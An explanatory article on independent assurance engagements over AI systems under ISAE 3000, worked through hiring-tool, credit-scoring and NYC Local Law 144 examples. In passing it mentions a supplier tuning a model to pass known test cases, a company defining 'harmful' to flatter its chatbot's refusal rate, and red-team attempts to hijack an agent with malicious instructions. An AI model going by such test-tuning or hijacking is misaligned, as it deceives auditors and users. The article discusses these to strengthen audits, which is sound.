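# Independent assurance engagements over AI systems and the standards that govern them

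## What is an assurance engagement?

In an assurance engagement, an independent auditor collects evidence about a subject, measures that subject against stated criteria, and reports a conclusion to people who did not do the checking. The most familiar kind is the annual audit of a company's accounts. Auditors do similar work on greenhouse gas figures, internal controls and compliance with contracts, and customers and governments now want the same sort of conclusion about AI systems. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has one general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which it did not write for AI. The standard uses the term "practitioner" for the auditor, who need not be an accountant.

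People who depend on an AI system mostly have to take its maker's word for how it behaves. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applications might tell customers that between January and June its tool shortlisted women and men at rates no more than three percentage points apart. An employer thinking of buying the tool has good reason to care whether that is true, but almost no way to check. The application logs are on the company's servers and contain other customers' data. The employer cannot see which applications the company counted, or whether it tried several ways of counting and published the most favorable result.

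*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Outsiders rarely learn the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The paper argues that more disclosure would only partly help, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Buyers also cannot tell a developer that pays for careful safety work from a careless one that can make similar claims for less money. In an assurance engagement, someone the buyer has grounds to trust examines the private material and reports a conclusion, while the material stays confidential.

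### The five elements

Under the IAASB framework that accompanies ISAE 3000, an assurance engagement has five elements: three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence, and a written report.

The three parties are the responsible party, the intended users and the auditor. The responsible party answers for what is being examined (here, the software company), and the intended users will make decisions based on the report (here, employers). The auditor can be neither. The software company may be one of the users, but not the only one, because the engagement is meant to raise someone else's confidence. Users can belong to the same organisation as the responsible party, as when a supervisory board wants assurance about information from the executives it oversees. There are two further roles, which are sometimes held by separate people. The "engaging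 party" commissions the work and agrees its terms, and the "measurer or evaluator" applies the criteria. The responsible party can fill both roles, so the software company may measure its own tool and then hire the auditor who checks the measurement.

The subject matter in the example is the tool's shortlisting over those six months. The IAASB distinguishes this from the "subject matter information", which is the result of measuring the subject matter against the criteria. Here that is the company's statement about the gap. The distinction matters because the auditor often reaches a conclusion about the statement without assessing the merits of the tool. A tool with a gap of ten points could receive a clean report if the company had stated that the gap was ten points.

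Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that an auditor can test a claim that selection rates stay within a set tolerance under a named standard, but not the bare claim that a system is fair. (Brown's firm, BABL AI, works in AI auditing and has an interest in the field adopting this approach.) For the screening tool, the criteria would have to define the selection rate (for example, shortlisted applicants divided by all applicants), which applications count and how large a gap is acceptable. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the users.

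The auditor checks the company's claim against evidence. Suppose the company's figures show that the tool shortlisted 3,000 of 20,000 women (15%) and 5,100 of 30,000 men (17%). The gap is two points, which appears to support the claim. The auditor then goes through the raw logs and finds that the company left out one customer, for which the tool shortlisted 60 of 2,000 women and 340 of 2,000 men. With those applications included, the rates are 13.9% and 17%, and the gap is 3.1 points. The company's statement is wrong, and it counts as a misstatement whether or not anyone intended it, because the IAASB's definition includes accidents and omissions as well as deliberate falsehoods. Whether exceeding the claimed limit by a tenth of a point is *material* is a separate judgement, which depends on whether it could reasonably change the decisions of employers who rely on the claim.

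The auditor needs evidence that is, in the IAASB's terms, "sufficient" (there is enough of it) and "appropriate" (its quality is good enough). More evidence may not make up for poor quality. What the auditor observes or recalculates directly is generally stronger evidence than answers from the company's staff. In the example, an interview with the company's data team might never have revealed the missing customer.

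The last element is a written report with a clear conclusion that gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the company's statement is fair in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the statement is materially misstated. An auditor who cannot get the evidence for either must qualify the conclusion, state that they express no conclusion (a disclaimer), or withdraw.

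### Who does the measuring

In the example so far, the software company has measured the gap and the auditor has checked the result. This is an attestation engagement, in which someone other than the auditor applies the criteria. In a direct engagement, the auditor would apply the criteria by calculating the two rates from the logs, then report the gap with a conclusion on it. The company would not need to publish any figure.

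In a direct engagement, the auditor calculates a figure for the client and also tests the records or measurements behind it. The IAASB gives the example of a greenhouse gas statement. Someone who only compiled the statement would not test the calibration of the monitoring devices, but an auditor in a direct engagement would, where relevant, to the same extent as in an attestation engagement. For the screening tool, the auditor would similarly test whether the logs record every application before calculating anything from them.

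The IAASB acknowledges that the auditor in a direct engagement cannot be independent of the figure, because the auditor produced it. The users instead rely on the auditor's independence from the tool, the company and the users themselves, and on the evidence behind the figure. The company cannot turn the work into an attestation engagement afterwards by signing a statement that adopts the auditor's figure as its own.

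The choice between an attestation and a direct engagement matters for AI systems because in an attestation engagement the company usually picks what to measure, and it can pick a metric that makes the system look good. A statement about the gap between women and men, for example, can be accurate without showing how the tool treats older applicants. The auditor's duty to judge whether the criteria are suitable gives some protection against this. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of merely validating the company's preselected approach. A direct engagement allows this, but the auditor needs the technical skill to run the measurement. The IAASB also wrote the specific requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements, so auditors have to adapt and supplement them for direct ones. Brown mentions an arrangement that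 may suit AI better than either, in which a specialist technical firm does the measuring and a separate auditor gives assurance on the result. This still counts as attestation, since the auditor is not the one who measured.

### Other kinds of checking

Many other kinds of work on AI systems involve experts, tests and reports, and people often call them auditing. The table shows what an employer could conclude about the screening tool from each kind.

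| Kind of work | What happens | What the employer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance engagement | An independent auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion against stated criteria | The company's claim about the gap is free of material error, with the level of confidence given in the report |
| Model evaluation | Someone, often the developer, measures how the system behaves | The tool produced this result on this test; how far to trust it depends on who ran the test and how |
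| Red-teaming | Testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave | The weaknesses they found exist; there may be others they missed |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | A certifier checks how the company governs its AI work | The company has a conforming management system; nothing follows about the gap |
| Agreed-upon procedures | An accountant carries out steps agreed in advance and lists the findings | The listed facts are so; what they add up to is for the employer to work out |
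| Consultancy | An adviser studies a problem and makes recommendations | Usually nothing, because the work is for the client's own use |
| Internal audit | A function inside the company reviews its governance, risk management and controls | The company has checked itself |

Evaluation and assurance are successive stages. Brown treats assurance as a layer above testing, in which an independent professional weighs the test evidence and gives an opinion that others can reasonably rely on. A developer's own evaluation may be technically better than anything an outsider could manage, but the employer still has only the developer's word for it. Red-team results can also serve as evidence for assurance. One successful attack shows that a weakness exists, although even a hundred failed attacks do little to show that the system has none.

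Brown uses a hiring model to illustrate the limits of certification. A company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a model with biased outputs, and an audit of its management system will not catch the bias. The certificate is meant to assess the organisation, so a buyer who treats it as an assessment of the product is misreading it.

Agreed-upon procedures are probably the easiest to mistake for assurance, because the same accountant may do either. Suppose the software company asks an accountant to draw 200 applications from the logs and compare each applicant's recorded sex with the original form. The accountant reports that 197 match and three do not, and does no further work. In an assurance engagement, the auditor would decide how many applications to draw. If the three mismatches made the auditor suspect a material error, the auditor would also have to keep investigating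 until it was clear whether they undermined the company's claim.

A consultant may run the same tests as an auditor, but the consultant and client agree on the scope between themselves, and generally only the client benefits. Internal audit is closer to an assurance engagement, because the IAASB describes it as a function that does both assurance and consulting work, and an outside auditor must ask about its main findings. But internal audit belongs to the responsible party, so it doesn't give the employer an independent check.

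Under the IAASB's framework, an auditor who reports on these other kinds of work should avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately. A testing firm that does not claim to follow the IAASB's standards is not bound by this rule. A reader therefore learns little from the word "audit" on a report about an AI system, and learns more by looking for the criteria, the evidence and the conclusion.

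### Where the standard comes from and what it covers

The IAASB sets the standards for how auditors carry out assurance work, and the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the code of ethics, including the rules on independence. According to the *Joint IESBA and IAASB Stakeholder Survey* (2026), both boards belong to a nonprofit foundation, and a separate Public Interest Oversight Board oversees them. An auditor who claims to follow ISAE 3000 must comply with the IESBA code or with requirements at least as demanding. The second option allows auditors from outside accountancy to use the standard.

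The IAASB issued the revised ISAE 3000 in December 2013, and it took effect for reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. The text has changed little since. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a national edition updated in 2022, has the same core definitions with newer references to the ethics code. In December 2024 IESBA approved new provisions for judging whether an external expert is competent, capable and objective enough for an auditor to use the expert's work. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains why it amended its own standards to match, and *IAASB makes targeted revisions*, in The Accountant, lists ISAE 3000 among the standards affected. The change is narrow, but it could matter for AI because an accountancy firm may well need outside machine-learning specialists to test a model.

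ISAE 3000 can cover almost any subject, provided people can identify it, measure it consistently against suitable criteria, and gather evidence about the result. The IAASB's own examples include the size of a leased property, the effectiveness of an audit committee, and the fitness for purpose of a software package, which is close to an AI system. ISAE 3000 excludes audits and reviews of historical financial information, which have their own standards, and sustainability reporting, which is now covered by ISSA 5000. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 remains in use for everything else, so it applies to assurance over AI.

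It looks likely to stay there for some time, because the current projects in the IAASB's *Work Plan* include neither a revision of ISAE 3000 nor a standard for AI assurance. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) discusses AI at length, but as a tool that auditors use or as part of the systems behind a client's accounts. There are faint signs of interest. The boards' survey lists AI governance among the subjects on which demand for assurance may grow, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) adds a study of which other subject-specific engagements fall within the board's remit. Its only example is the digital tagging of company reports.

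In its reply to the survey, the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sees no great need for new standards on emerging technology, including AI. It argues that existing principles are adequate if the IAASB adds timely guidance, and that prescriptive rules would take a long time to write and risk being out of date. Brown agrees that the structure is sound but thinks much of the content is still missing. ISAE 3000 gives auditors no criteria for judging an AI system, and it does not settle how many outputs make a sufficient sample when the system can respond differently from one run to the next.

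## How does an auditor carry out an engagement on an AI system?

In an ISAE 3000 engagement, the auditor first decides whether to accept the work. The auditor then agrees terms with the client, learns how the system works, decides how large an error would have to be to matter, identifies where errors are likely, collects and weighs evidence, and signs a report. The IAASB describes the work as iterative, and an unexpected finding late in the engagement can lead the auditor to revise the plan. According to *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the KPMG journal Compact, an AI engagement has the same basic structure as an ordinary IT audit. That seems right, although the evidence is often harder to get.

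Suppose a lender uses a credit-scoring model to decide loan applications. It buys the model from an outside supplier. The lender sends over an applicant's details, the supplier's model returns a risk score, and the lender's software refuses anyone whose score is too high. The lender wants reasonable assurance on two claims about 2025:

- The review claim: a trained person reviewed each of the 40,000 automated refusals within five days.
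- The accuracy claim: the model's accuracy was at least 75% in every quarter.

### Accepting the work and agreeing terms

ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to accept an engagement only if the auditor expects to be independent and competent, the criteria are suitable and available to readers, and the auditor can obtain the necessary evidence. The engagement must also have a "rational purpose". To judge this, the auditor might ask whether the lender is leaving out something less flattering, such as a second model it uses for car loans.

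The lender's claims are too vague to check because they don't define "trained", "review" or "accuracy". Suppose the lender publishes definitions of the first two. A trained person is someone who has passed the lender's credit course before doing the review. A review means reading the application and its supporting documents, then recording a reason for agreeing or disagreeing with the model. The lender also specifies that the five days run from the moment of refusal.

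Accuracy is harder to measure, because the lender can check it only on loans it granted; nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender waits until a loan is six months old and records whether the borrower has fallen three payments behind. It then pairs every loan that went bad with every loan that did not, and calculates the share of pairs in which the model had given the bad loan the riskier score. Random scores would give about 50%. Each quarter's figure covers the loans that turned six months old in that quarter.

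Access to evidence is probably the precondition that AI engagements are most likely to fail. The IAASB notes that evidence may be missing because of a company's retention policy or because the auditor was appointed too late. If the lender deletes its logs after 90 days, an auditor appointed in December cannot recover the logs from March. The supplier may also have retired an old version of the model, and it has no contract with the auditor. Before accepting the engagement, it makes sense for the auditor to ask the supplier whether it will answer questions and rerun old versions.

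The timing of an engagement can limit what an auditor is able to observe. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes trying out an assurance process on two real systems. A large company had already decommissioned its document-tagging tool, and a public agency was still testing its tool for allocating housing. An auditor can interview the people who built a retired system, as Kim and colleagues did, but cannot watch anyone use it.

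If the client restricts the work so much that the auditor expects to have to issue a disclaimer, the auditor must decline the engagement unless the law requires the engagement. A narrower engagement may still be possible. For example, if the supplier refused all cooperation, the auditor might examine only the review claim and make clear that the report does not cover accuracy.

The auditor and the lender then put the terms in a letter. For an AI system, it would be sensible for the letter to name the model versions in scope, bar the lender from deleting logs, and require notice of any update. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who later fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance cannot switch to limited assurance for that reason. The same rules say the auditor should be careful about describing detailed tests in advance, since this can make them too predictable. A supplier that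 knows the test cases can tune the model to pass them.

### Understanding the system

For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to understand the lender's internal controls over its figures and check that those controls exist. Asking staff about them is not enough. A good way to start is to follow one application from the online form to the refusal letter.

Suppose the auditor learns that the lender's software holds back every refusal letter until a reviewer with a current training record closes the case. This is a strong control if it works. The auditor also learns that the supplier replaced version 3.1 of the model, in use since early 2024, with version 3.2 in September 2025.

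The change of version undermines the accuracy claim. Loans granted in September do not turn six months old until March 2026, so all four accuracy figures for 2025 are for version 3.1. Nobody had yet measured the accuracy of the model making decisions in December, but most readers would assume that it had met the threshold. An auditor who started by checking the arithmetic could miss this.

The auditor also needs to understand how people use the model's output. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hiring. If recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, a tool can disadvantage a group by placing its members on later pages, and a bias measure that ignores page order may not show this. At the lender, the auditor would want to know whether reviewers see the model's score before they form their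 own view. If they do, their review might amount to little more than agreeing with the score.

### Materiality and risk

A single late review would make the review claim literally false, but the auditor's conclusion allows for errors too small to matter to the people relying on it. The auditor therefore has to decide how many failures would matter. Suppose the auditor sets this threshold, called materiality, at 400 refusals, or 1%. Small errors add up, so the auditor plans the work around a lower number, perhaps 250. Materiality would be the same for limited assurance, because it depends on what readers need and not on how much work the auditor does.

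Whether an error is material depends on more than its size. A hundred missed reviews may be immaterial if they are scattered at random, but they could point to discrimination if they all involve applicants who used the Spanish-language form. For the accuracy claim, the IAASB lists crossing a stated threshold as a separate factor. Quarterly accuracy of 74.9% is only slightly worse than 75%, but the difference could be material because the lender claimed at least 75%.

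The auditor then considers how each claim could be wrong. The IAASB splits engagement risk into the chances that an error arises, that the company's controls miss it, and that the auditor's own work misses it. For the review claim, the likely errors include refusals missing from the log, reviewers who click through without reading, and lapsed training. For the accuracy claim, the lender might have left loans that hurt the result out of the calculation or used scores from the wrong version.

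Software errors also tend to cluster, unlike a careless person's mistakes, because a wrong setting affects every case until someone fixes it. A small random sample from the whole year could easily miss a fault that lasted one weekend, so the auditor should closely examine outages, updates and changes of settings.

### Gathering evidence

The IAASB names seven techniques for gathering evidence. The table applies each to the lender.

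| Technique | What the auditor does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks reviewers how they reach a decision | They may not know, or may not admit, that they skip documents |
| Inspection | Reads training records, version histories and case files | A file can look complete although nobody read it |
| Observation | Sits with reviewers as they work | People take more care when someone is watching |
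| Confirmation | Asks the supplier how many applications it scored, and with which version | The supplier has a customer to please |
| Recalculation | Computes review times and accuracy from the raw data | Correct arithmetic on incomplete data still gives a wrong answer |
| Re-performance | Has stored applications scored again by the same version | A repeatable score can still be a bad one |
| Analytical procedures | Looks for odd patterns, such as a reviewer who closes 300 cases a day | An odd pattern may have an innocent cause |

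Some model testing falls under the seven procedures. Rerunning old inputs is re-performance, and computing an accuracy figure from recorded scores is recalculation. Feeding the model new or hostile inputs to see how it behaves does not fit neatly under any of them, but the IAASB offers its list only as examples. An auditor would need such tests to assess a claim that the model is fair or hard to manipulate. They would add little evidence about either of the lender's claims, which concern what happened in 2025.

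Compact suggests combining re-performance with manual calculation, in which the auditor applies the lender's rules and thresholds by hand to a sample of applications. This works for the cut-off that turns a score into a refusal, but not for the score itself if the model is too complex to calculate on paper. Re-performance is also harder with a system such as a chatbot, which may give a different answer each time, so the auditor has to decide in advance how much variation is acceptable.

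At the lender, the auditor starts by checking that the log is complete. The supplier confirms that it scored 110,600 applications in 2025, but the lender's log contains only 110,000. The auditor traces the other 600 to a weekend in June, when the main system failed and the lender switched to a backup. Nobody copied the backup's records into the main log. The backup also refused 220 people and sent their letters without any review.

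Because the log is electronic, the auditor can check all 40,000 recorded refusals for lateness instead of drawing a sample. In 130 cases, the review took longer than five days. The auditor also matches reviewers to training records and finds that one new employee reviewed another 90 refusals before passing the course. One reviewer spent only a few seconds on each case, so the auditor checks the files and finds that the applicants were under 18, which is reason enough for the lender to refuse them.

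The auditor finds stronger support for the accuracy figures. The auditor recalculates them from the raw repayment data and gets the same results as the lender (79%, 78%, 77% and 76%). The supplier reruns 200 stored applications through version 3.1, and the scores match those in the log. The auditor also checks that the lender used the scores from the day of each application. If the lender had instead rescored the old loans with version 3.2, and the supplier had trained that version on the same loans, the accuracy figures would have been too high because the training data would have included the outcomes being predicted.

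An auditor gets stronger evidence by recalculating a result from the raw records, and checking that those records are complete, than by checking the company's own evidence. Lam and colleagues have the company submit its evidence and the auditor then check whether it is truthful, for instance by watching the company repeat a calculation during an interview. This is quick, and it keeps the auditor at a distance from the testing. It would catch a made-up result, but probably not a data file from which someone had already removed the unfavorable loans.

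### Testing controls and testing outputs

The evidence so far comes from two kinds of test. Trying to send a refusal letter without a review tests a control, because it checks whether the lender's safeguard works. Working out how long each review took tests the output, meaning what the system and the people around it produced. Compact calls the first qualitative testing and the second quantitative testing, although a control test can also involve many numbers.

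In the lender's case, neither testing the control nor testing outputs is enough. The auditor could test the block on refusal letters, find that it works on the main system, and never learn that the backup lacked it. Output tests on the main log would also have missed the 220 refusals, which were not in it. The auditor found them by comparing the log with a record that someone else kept.

Output tests also depend on controls. If reviewers can change the times in the log, the intervals calculated from those times are weak evidence. So the auditor checks who can edit the log and whether edits leave a trace. The auditor might also enter made-up applications that the model is bound to refuse, to see whether each one reaches the review queue. In a reasonable assurance engagement, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to test controls when relying on them or when other tests cannot provide enough evidence.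 I expect this requirement to usually apply to AI systems, because nearly all the evidence comes from the company's own software.

Under ISAE 3000, the level of assurance applies to the conclusion, not to individual procedures. Compact therefore gives questionable advice when it recommends that the report separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as output testing, from those that support limited assurance, such as reviews of controls and documents. The IAASB in fact expects less testing of controls, if any, in limited assurance work.

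Some firms already report on controls around AI. BDO's *Obtaining Assurance Regarding Your AI Processes* says the firm has issued assurance reports covering AI-related processes. It also describes adding AI controls to a SOC 2 report, a common type of report on a technology company's security and related controls. If the lender's supplier had such a report, the auditor could use it as evidence that the supplier manages updates properly, but not that the model reached 75% accuracy.

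### Written representations and weighing the findings

Near the end of the engagement, the auditor asks the lender's senior managers to confirm in writing that they have provided all the relevant information they know of and that the claims reflect everything relevant. For an AI system, the auditor might also ask them to confirm that they have disclosed every model version in use and every accuracy calculation, including any with worse results. The auditor needs these letters, but they are never enough on their own and cannot replace a log that should exist. A refusal to sign is also evidence, because it casts doubt on the lender's other statements.

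The auditor then adds up the 220 refusals without a review, the 130 late reviews and the 90 reviews by an untrained employee, for a total of 440 errors. No group reaches the materiality level of 400 alone, but the total exceeds it, so the review claim is materially wrong.

The lender can still correct the misstatement by publishing the true figures. There were 40,220 automated refusals, and trained staff reviewed 39,780 of them on time. The auditor also asks the lender to explain that the accuracy figures describe version 3.1 and cover only loans it granted.

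The auditor also has to consider relevant events between the year-end and the date of the report. If the auditor signs in April 2026, the first results for version 3.2 will already be available. If they show an accuracy of 71%, the figures for 2025 would still be correct, but the auditor would probably want the lender to disclose the new result.

### Drafting the conclusion

The report has to identify the claims, the criteria, the level of assurance and each side's responsibilities. It also summarizes the work and describes any significant limits on what the measurements can show. The auditor may give a separate conclusion on each claim. If the lender makes the corrections, the conclusions might read:

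> In our opinion, the lender has fairly stated, in all material respects, that trained staff reviewed 39,780 of its 40,220 automated loan refusals in 2025 within five days, and that version 3.1 of its scoring model was at least 75% accurate in each quarter of 2025, measured on loans that the lender granted. We express no conclusion on version 3.2, or on how accurately the model scored refused applicants.

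Both conclusions are unmodified, which means the auditor has no reservations about the claims as the lender now words them. The auditor could add a paragraph drawing attention to the version change without weakening either conclusion.

Other findings would have led to other conclusions on the review claim:

| What happened | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The lender corrects its figures | Unmodified |
| The lender refuses to correct the 440 errors | Qualified: the claim is fairly stated except for those refusals |
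| Reviewers closed most cases without opening the documents | Adverse: the claim is not fairly stated |
| The lender lost the review log for July, and no other record exists | Probably qualified: the auditor could not check that month |
| Reviewers could change the log all year without leaving a trace, and nothing else shows when they worked | Disclaimer: the auditor expresses no conclusion |

The choice of conclusion depends on whether the problem is an error or a lack of evidence, and on whether it is "pervasive", which roughly means that it affects the claim as a whole or a substantial part of it. A material error leads to a qualified conclusion, or to an adverse one if the error is pervasive. Missing evidence leads to a qualified conclusion, or to a disclaimer if the possible effects are pervasive. Being unable to run one test does not matter if another provides enough evidence. For example,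 if the supplier had deleted version 3.1, the auditor might still get enough evidence from the original scores, provided that the controls over the log were good.

A single overall score can hide this distinction between bad results and missing evidence. KPMG's *When trust in AI matters, system cards keep score* (2026) includes a sample scorecard for an invented chatbot. Data integrity has no score because the tester could not get access to the outside suppliers' data sets, yet the chatbot still receives 88 out of 100, the average of the nine areas that do have scores. Counting data integrity as zero would lower the total to 79 and move the chatbot from "very high" to "high", but zero would also be arbitrary, since nobody knows how good the data is. The scorecard is not an assurance report. In an assurance report that covered data integrity, the auditor would normally give a qualified conclusion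 or a disclaimer because of the missing evidence.

Kim and colleagues handle the problem better by making the lowest of their four grades "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which works much like a disclaimer. DSSG's *Assurance report template*, from the same project, applies the grades to each stage of development as well as to the whole system, so readers can see where access was inadequate. However, putting this grade at the bottom of the scale makes inadequate access look worse than a poor result from a completed evaluation.

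### Published examples

The loan-scoring example in Compact is also invented. Its auditor examines an app called SmartLoan for fairness, reliability and security, using one control test and one output test for each. For fairness, the auditor reads the company's policies on reducing bias and compares approval rates across groups. For reliability, the auditor inspects the monitoring logs and reruns old applications. The tests are useful, but the article includes no results, materiality level or draft conclusion. It leaves out the hardest judgements, such as how large a gap in approval rates would lead the auditor to qualify the report.

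Real reports are easiest to find in hiring, because New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results. Several come from BABL AI, the firm of Lam, Brown and their co-authors. Its *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025) looks much like an ISAE 3000 attestation report. The auditor gives an opinion on the company's assertions about its bias testing and aims for reasonable assurance that they are free of material misstatement. BABL AI acknowledges that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms and says it followed the standards listed in the report.

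BABL AI is similarly careful about independence and scope in other reports. *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) states that the firm's fee does not depend on its decision. *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* takes no position on whether the law applies to the tool, and it does not cover the law's other requirements, such as notifying candidates.

The main audit criteria that Lam and colleagues published for the New York law require a company to define its data and groups, disclose the ratios between the groups' selection rates, put someone in charge of bias risks and carry out a risk assessment. None of the criteria sets a maximum gap between these rates, so a tool with a large gap could apparently pass if the company had measured and disclosed it properly.

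An independent certification of one of KPMG's own AI agents relied more heavily on output testing. KPMG reports that the agent, which interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise, went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to hijack it with malicious instructions. The certificate was issued under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and is not an ISAE 3000 report. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". To rely on the result, a reader would need to know more than the number of tests, including what counted as a failure, how many failures there were, and whether the version that passed is the one now in use.

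## What criteria can an AI system be judged against?

An auditor can test almost any claim about an AI system once the terms of the claim are defined. "Fair" and "safe" have no settled meaning, so someone has to choose criteria for them, and that choice often determines the result. ISAE 3000 doesn't prescribe the criteria but sets five tests they must meet. If the criteria fail, the auditor should decline the work or limit it to an aspect of the system for which suitable criteria exist. Offering limited instead of reasonable assurance doesn't solve the problem, because the same tests apply to both.

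### The five tests

The text of the standard, the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, defines the tests roughly as follows:

- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: they do not omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
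- Neutrality: they produce information that is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand the result.

The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria, which rules out "fair" and "safe" on their own. Suppose the company that sells the hiring tool says instead that its shortlisting rates for women and men are within three percentage points of each other, and the seller of a customer-service chatbot says it refuses at least 99% of harmful requests. These claims are much easier to check than "fair" and "safe", but neither comfortably passes all five tests.

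| Test | "Fair": rates within three points | "Safe": refuses 99% of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps an employer worried about sex discrimination, but not one who wants to know if the tool picks good workers | Helps if the test requests resemble what customers might really ask |
| Completeness | Leaves out race, age and disability | Leaves out dangerous answers to innocent questions |
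| Reliability | Good, once the company defines who counts as an applicant | Doubtful, because graders may disagree about partial answers and the chatbot may respond differently next time |
| Neutrality | The company chose a measure that flatters tools with low shortlisting rates | The company wrote the requests and may have trained the chatbot on them |
| Understandability | Easy to follow, though some readers will take it to rule out all discrimination | Easy to misread as "99% safe" |

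The hiring claim has a neutrality problem because a company whose tool rejects nearly everyone could make it without risking a breach. If the tool shortlists 4% of men and 1% of women, the gap is three percentage points and the claim is true, yet a man is four times as likely to be shortlisted.

The auditor has to weigh the five tests against each other, and more than one set of criteria can pass. In an example from the IAASB, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved, and another by the number of customers who bought again within three months. An auditor might accept either measure, although the same two companies could rank differently under each.

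Safety is probably the harder of the two claims to define. A hiring tool makes one main kind of decision, and the employer has a record of each decision. A chatbot can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and some of the worst may never have happened before. Someone has to list the harms before anyone can measure them, and the measurement will miss any harm left off the list.

### Where criteria come from

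Auditors can presume that criteria prescribed by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The IAASB extends this presumption to criteria issued by a recognized expert body after an open process, provided they are relevant to users' needs. It calls both kinds "established criteria". Brown observes that most criteria for AI are instead developed for the particular engagement, so the auditor has to do more to judge whether they are suitable.

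**Law** has the most authority, but legislation often imposes a duty without a way to measure compliance. For example, it may require reasonable steps against a risk without specifying which steps are enough. Someone else then has to define the criteria, and in the EU's mandatory audits of online platforms, the platforms themselves often did. Legislators can avoid this by prescribing a formula, as New York City did, but the formula may leave out much of what the law was meant to address.

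Management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are established criteria for how a company runs its AI work, but not for what a particular model does. Public bodies also publish more specific sets of criteria that are not part of legislation, such as the German government's criteria for AI cloud services.

**The AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security and fairness. NIST deliberately did not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so two lenders could follow the framework equally well even if one tolerates ten times as many wrong refusals as the other. An auditor could check whether a lender had met its own targets, but only if the lender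 had written them first.

**Numerical metrics** are the easiest criteria to apply consistently, but choosing between them is difficult. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but it selects 40% of the women and 50% of the men. Equalizing the rates at 45% would mean rejecting five qualified men and shortlisting five unqualified women. Some people would call the first result fair, and others the second. The employer's idea of who is qualified may also be biased, in which case the first tool is less accurate than it looks. An auditor can check the calculations for either metric, but this doesn't settle which definition of fairness to use.

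**Rules that a company writes for itself** are often unavoidable with a new kind of system, because nobody else may have written any, and the company may understand the system's weaknesses better than outsiders do. The danger is that the company writes a test it already knows it will pass. Suppose the chatbot company tests the chatbot on ten categories of harmful request, finds that it does badly on two, and defines "harmful" as the other eight. The 99% figure is then correct, and an auditor who only recalculates it will find nothing wrong.

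Under the IAASB's guidance on ISAE 3000, criteria designed for one engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its users. Ideally, the users or whoever commissions the work also acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. The engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the users helped choose the criteria. A bank that buys a model can do this, but the millions of people who use a public chatbot cannot. On their behalf, the auditor would have to ask the company when it chose the criteria, what else it measured, and why it dropped anything. It would also help if the company published its criteria before running the tests.

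### New York City's Local Law 144

The fullest evidence on precise legal criteria comes from Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software. The city passed it in 2021 and issued the final rules in April 2023, and it took effect that July. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the nation.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool falls within the rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that uses such a tool must commission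 the yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The audit must report how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Its main measure is the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates it from each group's selection rate:

> impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

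Here are invented figures for an employer with 4,000 applicants:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| White women | 1,000 | 190 | 19% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 1,000 | 190 | 19% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 0.70 |

The tool selected 19.5% of men and 16.5% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.85. The figures by race alone are the same. The results have to be broken down by sex and race together to show how much worse Black women did.

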